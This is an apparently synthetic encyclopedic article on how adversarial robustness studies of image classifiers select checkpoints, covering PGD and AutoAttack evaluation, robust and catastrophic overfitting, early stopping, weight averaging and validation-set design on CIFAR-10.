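# Choosing models by validation accuracy under attack in adversarial robustness research

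## Adversarial training, robust accuracy and the choices a study must make

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs. In most studies of it, researchers train an image classifier with some defence, attack it, and report the share of images it still classifies correctly. A single training run yields many candidate models, because the parameters change with every pass over the data, and most studies make several runs with different settings or random seeds. The researchers must choose one candidate to report. They usually choose it using an attack that takes little compute, then measure its accuracy under one that takes more, so the published figure depends on both the defence and how they chose the model.

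### Adversarial examples and threat models

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an altered image that is close to the original under some measure of distance but that the classifier labels incorrectly. The two images look the same to a person.

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and may change, including how far an altered input may be from the original. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. In the most common threat model for images, the attacker wants any wrong label, knows the whole network including its parameters (the "white-box" setting), and may change every colour value by at most a fixed amount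 ε. This last condition is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the change to the image and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value.

The standard test bed is CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, and the usual limit on the change to each colour value is 8/255. Image files store each red, green and blue value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move each value up or down by up to eight levels. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and therefore 3,072 such values, and the attacker may change all of them at once. Counting whole levels only, that allows up to 17^3,072 versions of one photograph, which is too many to check.

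### Training against an attack

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small on the training images. Adversarial training makes the loss small on the worst permitted version of each image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\right]$$

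Here θ is the network's parameters, f the network, x an image and y its correct label. The loss ℓ is usually the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives the correct label. The inner maximisation attacks the current network, and the outer minimisation trains it.

For the inner problem researchers settle for an approximation, and the usual one is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random change within the limit and repeats one update, which Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, express as a step followed by a clip:

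$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\left(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(t)}),\,y)\right)$$

In this example, a colour value starts at 120, the limit on its change is 8 levels and the step size α is 2 levels. The random start has already raised the value by 7, to 127. The attack computes the gradient of the loss for this value and gets a positive number, say 0.003, so a brighter pixel would raise the loss. The attack uses only the sign, so a gradient of 3 would have the same effect. The step takes the change from 7 to 9, the clip cuts it back to 8, and the value becomes 128. If the gradient is negative at the next step, the change falls to 6 and the value to 126. Implementations also keep every value between 0 and 255. The attack updates all 3,072 values in this way at the same time. PGD-10 takes ten such steps, which total 20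 levels, more than the 16 between the two ends of the permitted range.

Adversarial training runs this attack on every batch of images, updates the parameters on the altered batch, and goes on to the next. A widely used variant is TRADES, by Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split robust error into two parts: the examples that the model gets wrong without any attack, and those that it gets right but that lie so near a decision boundary that a permitted change can push them across. TRADES has a separate term for each part. In the form that Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, use, the loss for one image is

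$$\ell(f_\theta(x),\,y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,f_\theta(x)\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second penalizes predictions that change under attack, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL to measure how far apart the predicted probabilities for the unaltered and attacked images are. The penalty does not use the correct label.

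The weight β (1/λ in the original paper) controls how much clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images classified correctly, TRADES gives up for robustness. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β and attacked each model with 20 steps of PGD. At β = 0.1, clean accuracy was 91.31% and robust accuracy was 26.53%. At β = 1 they were 87.01% and 44.68%, and at β = 5 they were 81.72% and 50.64%. All of these models count as "TRADES on CIFAR-10", so a study must choose β before it can report a TRADES result.

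### Why measured robustness is an upper bound

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy as the fraction of data points that the classifier labels correctly under every permitted change. Computing it exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard under limits of this kind even for single-layer networks. Researchers therefore run an attack and measure the fraction of images that the model still classifies correctly, which is nearly always what "robust accuracy" means in a results table.

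The count can err in one direction only. When the attack finds a change that fools the model, the matter is settled for that image. When the attack fails, a harmful change may still exist that a better search would have found. For any attack A, then,

$$\text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy under } A$$

and a second attack on the survivors can only lower the right-hand side. Athalye and colleagues point out the asymmetry behind this: to break a defence takes one working attack, while its defender must show that no attack works.

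A lower bound requires a mathematical proof, or certificate, that no permitted change to the input alters the predicted label. The two bounds nearly meet for a classifier of handwritten digits that Croce and Hein (2020) attacked in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. The classifier had been trained to be certifiable. Its certificates guaranteed an accuracy of 93.32%, and its accuracy under the attacks was 93.96%, so the true figure lies within a range of 0.64 points. Its developers had reported 96.38% under their own attack. Such a narrow range is rare because certificates often guarantee far less than the true accuracy, especially for networks that weren't trained to be certifiable. For most models, only the upper bound is informative. A model that beats another under a given attack may be more robust, or its errors may only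 be harder for that attack to find.

### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

Gradient masking is the extreme case of adversarial examples being hard to find. They still exist, but gradient attacks fail because the model's gradients are useless for finding them.

Its simplest cause is scale. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and converts the logits into probabilities. Write z_i for the logit of class i and p_i for its probability. The gradient that PGD follows is then

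$$\nabla_x \ell = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

With two classes and logits of 5 and 3, the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12, and the gradient is informative. Multiplying both logits by 100 leaves the model's decisions unchanged, but the second probability falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, and the first becomes exactly 1. Every term of the gradient is then zero, so PGD, which steps according to the gradient's sign, stays at its starting point.

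Croce and Hein tested a defence published in 2019 whose measured robustness depended heavily on the attack used. Its clean accuracy was 81.30%. An attack on the cross-entropy loss lowered this only to 79.67%, but a set of four attacks lowered it to 40.22%. Plain PGD also gave a much more accurate estimate of robust accuracy when they divided the model's logits by a constant, which changes none of its decisions.

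Masking can also arise unintentionally during training. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) tracked a network through a sudden collapse of its robustness. Its robust accuracy rose to 86% under three-step PGD, but ten-step PGD broke the same network. Other defences mask gradients by design, through operations that have no derivative, randomness at test time, or computations so deep that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on such effects. They broke six of those completely and the seventh in part, using adaptive attacks, each built for a particular defence.

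Adaptive attacks take expert work for every new model. Croce and Hein wanted a test that anyone could run without tuning, and AutoAttack, the result, combines four attacks:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with a step size that the attack halves whenever progress stalls.
- Targeted APGD-DLR runs the same search towards each of nine wrong classes in turn, on a loss that divides one difference of logits by another, so that the scale of the logits cancels out.
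- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that carries the image across the boundary into a chosen wrong class.
- Square Attack uses no gradients at all and searches at random, with up to 5,000 queries to the model.

Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly against all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from published defences. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for 48 of them, and by more than ten percentage points for 13. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and did not claim that it finds every adversarial example.

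### Training, validation and test data

A study needs three separate sets of examples. The training data determine the parameters, so accuracy on them overstates how well the network will do on new images. Researchers use the validation data to compare finished candidates, such as checkpoints (copies of the parameters saved during a run) or values of a hyperparameter (a setting like β that training does not adjust). The network is not trained on these images, but the winner's score on them is still inflated, though less so, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. The reported figure therefore comes from the test data, which should play no part in any choice.

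CIFAR-10 comes with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images but no validation set, so researchers must make their own. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and warned that choosing a checkpoint by its test performance leaks information from the test set. *MemLoss* (2025) still selects the best checkpoint by its accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack on the test set, then runs AutoAttack.

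### One study from start to finish

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty adversarial training methods, most of them less compute-intensive substitutes for multi-step PGD training. Its procedure on CIFAR-10 is typical, but other researchers have made different choices at each step.

1. They fix the task: the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, a ResNet-18 for every method, and no images from outside the dataset. The decision is what all the competitors must share.
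2. Before training, they set aside 1,000 of the 50,000 training images. They decide where the validation data come from and how many there are. Gowal and colleagues used 1,024.
3. They train each method for 100 epochs, or passes over the data, with the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule and batch size. A separate file holds the settings peculiar to each method. Someone has to decide those values too, and how much effort to spend on finding them.
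4. During training they attack the validation images with PGD-10. Pan, who reuses the protocol, describes a check after every epoch, which gives 100 scores per run. The decisions are how often to check and with which validation attack. Gowal and colleagues took 40 steps.
5. They keep the checkpoint with the highest score. This selection rule involves two decisions, to maximise robust accuracy alone and to look back over the whole run. The second matters because of robust overfitting, a fall in robust accuracy on unseen images late in training.
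6. They repeat everything with three random seeds and report the mean and the standard deviation. Gowal and colleagues trained two models for each setting and went on with whichever scored higher on the validation images. The decision is whether to average over luck or to select on it.
7. They run the final evaluation on the test images, with PGD of 10, 20 and 50 steps, AutoAttack and one supplementary attack. The last decision is which of these figures to treat as the result, and public benchmarks add rules of their own.

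In symbols, if θ₁ to θ₁₀₀ are the checkpoints of one run, V the validation images and T the test images, the study chooses

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\max_{\theta_t}\; \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{PGD-10}}(\theta_t;\,V) \quad\text{and reports}\quad \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{AutoAttack}}(\hat{\theta};\,T)$$

Both the attack and the data change between the two expressions. Using different data guards against choosing a checkpoint that scored well by chance, and using a different attack saves compute. PGD-10 takes ten gradient steps per image. With Croce and Hein's settings, AutoAttack can take 1,900 gradient-based iterations and 5,000 further queries on an image that withstands every attack, and few groups have the compute to run it on every checkpoint of every run.

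For standard adversarial training with PGD, Pan and Yao report a clean accuracy of 85.35% and a robust accuracy of 48.35% under PGD-10, 46.74% under PGD-20, 46.31% under PGD-50 and 44.33% under AutoAttack. Increasing PGD from 20 to 50 steps lowered robust accuracy by less than half a point, while switching from PGD-50 to AutoAttack's mixture of attacks lowered it by about two. Accuracy under PGD-10, the validation attack, therefore overstated the robustness of these models by about four points. This doesn't affect the choice of model if every candidate loses about four points under AutoAttack, but PGD-10 can rank the wrong candidate first if one loses two points and another loses eight.

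## When to stop training

Training an ordinary image classifier for too long seldom does much harm, because accuracy on new images usually keeps rising or levels off, even after the network fits every training image. Many researchers still save the checkpoint with the best validation score, but as Rice and colleagues note, it tends to come from the end of the run. In adversarial training, the best checkpoint often comes much earlier, because robust accuracy on new images peaks and then falls for the rest of the run, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. A study that reports the last checkpoint can therefore understate the robust accuracy the method achieved by eight percentage points or more.

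### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues called this decline robust overfitting. In their main experiment, they trained a Wide ResNet, a network with 28 layers and ten times the usual number of channels, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, using PGD-10 and the limit of 8/255. The learning rate, which scales every parameter update, started at 0.1 and dropped by a factor of ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust error (the share of images misclassified under attack) reached a low of 43.2% on the test images shortly after the first drop, but averaged 51.4% over the last five epochs. Meanwhile, clean error fell from 13.9% to 13.4%, so anyone who watched only clean accuracy would have thought the model was still improving.

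They found the same pattern on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs:

| Dataset | ℓ∞ limit | Lowest robust error | Final robust error | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
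| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |

When the attack was limited by the Euclidean length of the change, robust error rose by between 1.2 points on SVHN and 31.8 on ImageNet. The ImageNet results are the least clear-cut. Rice and colleagues continued training published models rather than starting from scratch, and robust error still varied in the last five epochs, with a standard deviation of almost nine points. Clean error also rose, from 37.0% to 50.5%, so these models were getting worse at classification in general. The lowest errors in the table were measured on the test images themselves, though using a held-out validation set on CIFAR-10 gave almost the same result.

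When Rice and colleagues doubled the width of their CIFAR-10 network, the lowest robust error fell to 41.8% and the final robust error to 48.8%, which still left a gap of seven points.

Researchers still debate why adversarial training overfits in this way. In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trace the overfitting to difficult training images. They ranked the CIFAR-10 images by average loss over a training run and then trained new networks on 10,000 images at a time. Robust accuracy on the test set fell late in training with a random 10,000 images, but not with the easiest 10,000. Many of the hardest 10,000 were atypical, and some were ambiguous or mislabelled. PGD training on these produced almost no robustness on new images, even with longer training or a different optimiser, although ordinary training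 on them still gave useful accuracy.

The attack limit also affects robust overfitting. To fit an image under attack, a network must give the same label to every input within the limit around it, so fitting an odd or mislabelled image distorts the network's output across that whole region. Liu and colleagues proved a lower bound on how sharply the output can change with the input in a network that fits its training set under attack. The bound rises with both the difficulty of the images and the attack limit. Consistent with this, *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 was severe at 8/255 and much milder at 2/255.

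Zhang, Backes and Zhang (2023), in *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization*, compared the best and last checkpoints. The last one classified attacked training images correctly and very confidently, but did much worse on attacked test images. The best one was less certain and behaved more similarly on the two sets. They suspect that overconfidence causes the decline. Overconfidence may equally be a symptom, since a network that has fitted its hardest images will also be confident about them.

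### Early stopping

The standard remedy is early stopping, which in most robustness studies works as follows:

1. Set aside some validation images and set the best score so far, b, to zero.
2. Train for one epoch.
3. Attack every validation image against the current parameters θ, and compute the robust accuracy a.
4. If a is greater than b, set b to a and save a copy of θ in place of the old one.
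5. Return to step 2 until the planned number of epochs is over, then restore the saved copy.

Step 3 needs a fresh attack every time, because adversarial images from an earlier epoch target an earlier network. With 49,000 training images, 1,000 validation images and the same ten-step attack on both, this adds about 2% to the computation. For example, in *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) trained for 200 epochs, used PGD-20 on 1,024 validation images and kept the model with the highest score.

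Although the procedure is called early stopping, researchers complete the planned training run and then choose the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy under attack. They could save compute by halting once that accuracy has failed to improve for, say, 20 epochs. With a schedule like that of Rice and colleagues, however, they might halt on the plateau before the first learning-rate drop and never reach the best checkpoint.

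Other remedies for overfitting might have made early stopping unnecessary. Rice and colleagues tested five on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network, ResNet-18, using the best setting they found for each. Two, ℓ1 and ℓ2 regularisation, penalise large parameters. Cutout blanks a random square of each training image, and mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. The fifth adds 500,000 unlabelled photographs, which an ordinary classifier labels first.

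| Method | Final robust error | Lowest robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on validation images | 46.9% | 46.7% |
| ℓ1 regularisation | 53.0% | 48.6% |
| ℓ2 regularisation | 55.2% | 46.4% |
| Cutout | 48.8% | 46.7% |
| Mixup | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| Extra photographs | 47.1% | 40.2% |

The final figure in the first row is for the checkpoint chosen using the validation images. (An appendix to the paper gives a final error of 51.4% for ℓ2 regularisation, which would put it ahead of ℓ1 regularisation but still behind the other methods.) None of the five did better than early stopping when training ran to the end. Penalties strong enough to prevent overfitting made the network do equally badly on training and test images. Only the extra photographs clearly improved on early stopping, and only in combination with it. With them, robust error no longer climbed steadily, but it varied by almost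 ten points from epoch to epoch, even after the training error had settled, so the choice of checkpoint still mattered a great deal.

### The short peak after a learning-rate drop

In the CIFAR-10 runs, the best checkpoint comes just after the learning rate drops. While the rate is high, each update changes the parameters too much for them to settle. After the drop they settle quickly, and robust accuracy jumps on both training and test images. With further small updates, the network starts to fit quirks of individual training images, and robust accuracy on the test images starts to fall.

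Rice and colleagues found that smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent robust overfitting. They tried a staircase of many small drops, a linear decline, a cosine curve, and a cycle in which the rate rises and then falls to zero. All of them still overfitted, and none reached as low an error as the schedule with a sudden drop. Changing the size of the drop had more effect. For the ResNet-18, the lowest robust error was 46.7% when the rate fell from 0.1 to 0.01, 46.0% when it fell to 0.006, and 49.3% when it fell only to 0.05. The sudden drop therefore produces the best checkpoint but also makes that checkpoint easy to miss.

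How easily researchers can recover the best checkpoint depends on how often they save one. Rice and colleagues reran TRADES with its own schedule, in which the learning rate drops at epochs 75 and 90 of 100. The checkpoint right after the first drop had the lowest robust error of the whole run. A study that saved every tenth epoch would have kept checkpoints from epochs 70 and 80 and missed the best one. The public TRADES code avoids this problem without a validation step. It trains for only 76 epochs, one more than it takes to reach the first drop, so the fixed length acts as a stopping rule.

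Short schedules can hide a stopping rule in the same way. Rice and colleagues used a single-step attack, which takes less compute, and a cyclic learning-rate schedule. Their 50-epoch run ended at a robust error of 53.22%, about the same as the best checkpoint (53.7%) of a 200-epoch run with sudden learning-rate drops. The last checkpoint was good enough to report only because they had chosen the run's length carefully, since the network was undertrained with fewer epochs and overfitted with more. A study that reports "the last epoch" of a run like this has still selected a stopping point, and readers need to know which data and which attack guided the choice.

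### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can fail in a more abrupt way. To save compute, it replaces PGD with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one large step in place of many small ones:

$$\delta = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\left(\delta_0 + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta_0),\,y)\right)$$

In the original version, the starting change δ₀ is zero and the step α equals the limit ε. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network this way. It classified 85.18% of clean images correctly, but 0.00% under a 50-step PGD attack with ten random restarts. When they started from a random δ₀ and took steps of 10/255, clean accuracy was 83.81% and robust accuracy was 46.06%. With steps of 16/255, robust accuracy was zero again.

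Wong and colleagues used the term catastrophic overfitting for a failure in which a reasonably robust network loses all its robustness to PGD within a couple of epochs, while still withstanding the FGSM attack used in training. One likely reason is that the training attack varies too little. From a zero start, FGSM raises or lowers a colour value by exactly eight levels or leaves it unchanged, and the network becomes robust to only those changes. When Wong and colleagues ran PGD on collapsed networks, it tended to find changes of intermediate size.

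Pan recorded the collapse at much finer resolution, with a checkpoint every 25 batches. Validation accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% between one epoch and the next, mostly within 75 batches. In checkpoints 100 batches apart, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% across the collapse. The training loss was not a useful warning sign either, because it stayed within 7.5% of its level along a straight line from robust parameters to collapsed ones.

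To catch the collapse, Wong and colleagues attacked one minibatch of training images with five steps of PGD at the end of each epoch. If accuracy suddenly dropped, they stopped training and used the network from before the collapse. Training images are enough to detect the collapse because a collapsed network fails on them too. They would not reveal robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. A multi-step attack on validation images can reveal both problems.

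The check needs enough steps, because accuracy under three-step PGD rose during the collapse that Pan tracked. Even under PGD-10, one of Pan's collapsed runs kept a high validation score after losing its robustness on the test set, so early stopping would not have rejected it.

Stopping before the collapse only partly saves a run. It raised the robust accuracy of Wong and colleagues' two failed variants from zero to 38.86% and 40.38%, compared with 46.06% for the variant that didn't collapse. Their clean accuracy was only about 71%, because the checkpoints came from early in training. Runs that avoid the collapse still need early stopping. Rice and colleagues reduced the FGSM step to 7/255 to prevent the collapse, and robust error still rose from 53.7% to 59.8% by the end of a long run.

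### Weight averaging

Weight averaging makes the choice of checkpoint less delicate. Alongside the parameters θ that training updates, the researchers keep a second set θ′, and after every update they compute

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

Gowal and colleagues train the network with θ but validate and report it with θ′, a running average of θ. The decay rate τ is slightly below 1, so older parameters count for less and less. For their strongest models, they set τ to 0.995 for every 1,024 training examples. A given set of parameters then loses half its weight in the average after about 138 steps of that size, or just under three epochs of CIFAR-10.

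In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, averaging raised robust accuracy by 1.41 points on CIFAR-10 alone and by 0.73 points with extra data. The averaged network also held its high accuracy for about 25 epochs, so a validation check was much more likely to find a good checkpoint. They suggest that this may account for some of the gain. The peak is wider partly because θ′ follows slowly when θ moves away from a robust setting. Averaging also cancels much of the back-and-forth between successive updates and tends to settle where small changes in the parameters have little effect on the loss.

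The gain from weight averaging can be much larger. In the FastAT Benchmark results that Pan tabulates, a ResNet-18 reaches 44.33% under AutoAttack with plain PGD training and 50.49% with weight averaging added. Both figures come from the checkpoints with the highest validation scores. If a new defence uses weight averaging and its baseline does not, much of the defence's apparent advantage may come from the averaging.

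Averaging parameters can also rescue a run from catastrophic overfitting. As Pan's FGSM network collapsed, the averaged network kept a PGD-10 accuracy of 44–46% when Pan recomputed its normalisation statistics on training images. With the old statistics, it did no better than chance. Pan therefore added a guard to a different single-step method. If validation accuracy falls more than eight points below its best value so far, the guard replaces the current parameters with the averaged ones and training continues.

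The threshold must lie between the normal dips in the score and the drops that mark a collapse. In healthy runs the score never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while in the first bad epoch of every collapse it fell at least 9.6. On one seed, a run with a threshold of eight points finished with 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. A threshold of ten delayed the reset by one epoch. By then the average had absorbed too many collapsed parameters, and the run finished at 7.94%. None of the four guarded CIFAR-10 runs ended in collapse, but Pan points out that four runs are too few to rule out a true failure rate of up to 53%. The guard failed on plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts away as well. Because the validation images now influence training, the score on them is a less independent measure than in ordinary early stopping.

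### Large training sets and newer methods

Weight averaging does not close the gap between the best and last checkpoints when training data are scarce, but a large supply of extra images can. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) reports that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 disappeared with 500,000 extra images. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, measured how the gap shrinks. They generated new CIFAR-10 images with a diffusion model, which learns to produce images by removing noise, and trained Wide ResNets for 400 epochs with TRADES and weight averaging. They chose the best epoch by PGD-40 on validation images and then ran AutoAttack on the test set:

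| Generated images | Best epoch | AutoAttack accuracy, best epoch | AutoAttack accuracy, last epoch | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% | −9.08 |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71% | 48.85% | −6.86 |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% | −5.43 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91% | 59.11% | −0.80 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% | +0.01 |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35% | 63.50% | +0.15 |
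| 50 million | 395 | 64.53% | 64.51% | −0.02 |

All the runs had the same number of updates, so the network saw each generated image fewer times when there were more of them. Generated images made up 70% of the training images, or 14 million per run. The network saw each one about 280 times with a set of 50,000 and about 28 times with a set of 500,000. From 500,000 upwards, the remaining differences are about as large as the variation between repeated runs (a standard deviation of 0.12 points over five runs with a million images).

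The effect of longer training also depended on the amount of data. With 20 million generated images, the last checkpoint's accuracy rose from 63.84% after 400 epochs to 67.30% after 2,400. Without generated images, training for 800 epochs instead of 400 lowered the best checkpoint's accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%. Wang and colleagues kept early stopping as a default because it helps with small datasets and does no harm with large ones.

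These still appear to be the most detailed measurements of the gap with generated data. The strongest classifiers still use such data. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) combines them with a second training signal from diffusion models and reports gains on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For such models, the choice between the best and last checkpoints probably matters little if the generated set is large enough.

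But many studies of new training methods still use only the original images, and there the gap between the best and last checkpoints remains. The severe overfitting at 8/255 in the 2025 study of cross-class features is one example. Some newer methods reduce the gap. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) gives results for both the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy and the last one. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, its method's accuracy under an iterated form of FGSM fell from 24.30% at the best checkpoint to 23.40% at the last.

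### Reporting best and last

Many papers report robust error at both the best and the last checkpoint. The difference shows how much the method depends on stopping at the right time, and having both figures lets readers compare methods at the same kind of checkpoint. Suppose a new defence has a robust error of 46% on CIFAR-10. It would look more than five points better than the last checkpoint of Rice and colleagues' plain adversarial training (51.4%), but almost three points worse than the best (43.2%).

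Results at the best and last checkpoints can rank methods differently, even when a study treats all its methods alike. In Rice and colleagues' comparison of remedies, ℓ2 regularisation was slightly ahead of cutout at the best checkpoint, with a robust error of 46.4% against 46.7%, but several points behind at the last. The best-checkpoint results are the relevant ones for someone who will use early stopping anyway, while the last-checkpoint results matter to someone who cannot spare validation images or run the attacks.

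"Best" and "final" don't have fixed meanings, though. Rice and colleagues average the "final" error over five epochs, while Wang and colleagues report only the last epoch. In one of Wang and colleagues' tables, the early-stopped figure is the test accuracy at the epoch they selected using validation images. In another, the "best" PGD accuracy is the highest value at any point in training, and only the AutoAttack column uses the selected epoch, because running AutoAttack on every checkpoint would have taken too much compute.

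A small gap doesn't prove that a method is good. A heavily regularised network may have no gap because it never became very robust. The run may also have been too short for overfitting to begin, as when Rice and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with the 100-epoch TRADES schedule and saw no decline.

A large gap is also ambiguous, since a steady decline over 100 epochs and a collapse within 75 batches can produce the same two robust accuracies. Clean accuracy at both checkpoints adds some information. In Wong and colleagues' zero-start FGSM experiment, early stopping raised robust accuracy from 0.00% to 38.86% but lowered clean accuracy from 85.18% to 71.14%, a drop that a table of robust accuracies would omit. A plot of clean and robust accuracy at every epoch shows when the decline began and how long the peak lasted. Rice and colleagues urged researchers to examine these curves when selecting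 a model.

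## Building the validation set, and what happens when the test set is used instead

Early stopping needs images on which to compare checkpoints. Researchers can hold out some of CIFAR-10's training images for this, or they can use the test images, in which case the final result is no longer independent. Many papers select checkpoints on the test images, including some that advise against it. In realistic cases this raises the reported robust accuracy by a fraction of a percentage point. That is small compared with the eight points that early stopping can add, but some new defences beat their rivals by an equally small margin.

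### Where the images come from

Rice and colleagues withheld 1,000 images, or 2% of the training set, and most later studies have withheld about the same number. Gowal and colleagues withheld 1,024 and trained two networks per setting. From each run they kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD-40 accuracy on the withheld images. They then selected the higher-scoring of the two checkpoints and used only that one in the final evaluation on all 10,000 test images.

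The test images had no influence on the second stage, so it doesn't bias the test result, but that result describes the better of two runs rather than a typical one. Ten runs with the default settings had a standard deviation of 0.23 points, so even a perfect choice between two runs would add only about 0.13 points on average.

Withholding images for validation leaves fewer for training. Losing 2% probably matters little, but a validation set as large as the test set would take 20%. In other areas of machine learning, researchers often recover the lost data by retraining. They note the epoch with the best validation result, then train a new network on all the data for that many epochs. This is riskier in adversarial training, because accuracy under attack may peak for only a few epochs after a learning-rate drop, and the second run may peak at a different epoch. The second run also has no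 validation images left for detecting a collapse. Cross-validation, in which each part of the training set serves in turn as the validation set, avoids relying on one small sample but multiplies the number of training runs.

Researchers can also divide the test set, for example into 1,000 images for selection and 9,000 for the final evaluation. The network can then train on all 50,000 training images, and the final figure is only slightly less precise. However, it isn't strictly comparable with published results on the full 10,000. If the researchers report accuracy on all 10,000 anyway, a tenth of those images were used for selection, so the figure includes a tenth of the selection bias.

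The term "validation set" can be ambiguous in work on ImageNet. The labels of the official test set are not public, so most papers report their results on the official validation set. "We selected the model on validation accuracy" can then mean that the researchers selected the model on the same images they used for their reported results.

### Class balance and duplicates

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes. A random sample of 1,000 contains about 100 per class, with a standard deviation of about nine, so one class may easily have 115 images and another 85. Suppose the network correctly classifies 30% of attacked images in the first class and 75% in the second. The imbalance would then lower measured robust accuracy by about 0.7 points.

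Having too many images from hard classes in the validation set lowers every checkpoint's score by a similar amount, so it rarely changes which one is selected. It can matter when the candidates are good at different classes, as models from different training methods might be. Drawing exactly 100 images from each CIFAR-10 class removes the problem without enlarging the set. On CIFAR-100, 1,000 images provide only ten per class. That is enough for an overall score, but the robust accuracy of a single class would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

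Duplicates are a more serious concern when a study trains on extra data. Gowal and colleagues took 500,000 extra photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that also supplied the photographs in CIFAR-10, so some may be near-copies of validation images. Generated images can be near-copies too, because a diffusion model fitted to all 50,000 training images has been fitted to the validation images and may reproduce some of them closely. The classifier that labels the extra photographs can also leak information about the validation images if it was trained on them.

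Suppose 20 of 1,000 validation images have near-copies in the training data, and the network eventually memorises them all. Robust accuracy on these 20 rises from 53% to 100%, which adds about 0.9 points to the validation score. Because memorisation happens late in training, the increase can hide the start of robust overfitting and lead researchers to choose a later checkpoint than they would using the test images. To prevent this, researchers have to set aside the validation images before training the generator or the labelling classifier, and search the extra data for near-copies of validation images as well as test images.

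### How precise the score is

The validation score is a proportion, so its sampling error follows from the binomial distribution. If the true robust accuracy is p and there are n images, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a robust accuracy of 53%, the standard error is 1.6 points for 1,000 images and 0.5 points for 10,000. A network that scores 53% on 1,000 images could have a true accuracy anywhere from 50% to 56%, so it may be hard to choose between checkpoints that differ by one point.

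It is less difficult than that, because all the checkpoints face the same images. If the sample happens to contain many hard photographs, every score falls and the comparison is hardly affected. Only the images on which two models disagree matter, meaning those that one classifies correctly under attack and the other does not. Call the share of such images d. If the two models are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and the standard error of the difference between their scores is

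$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

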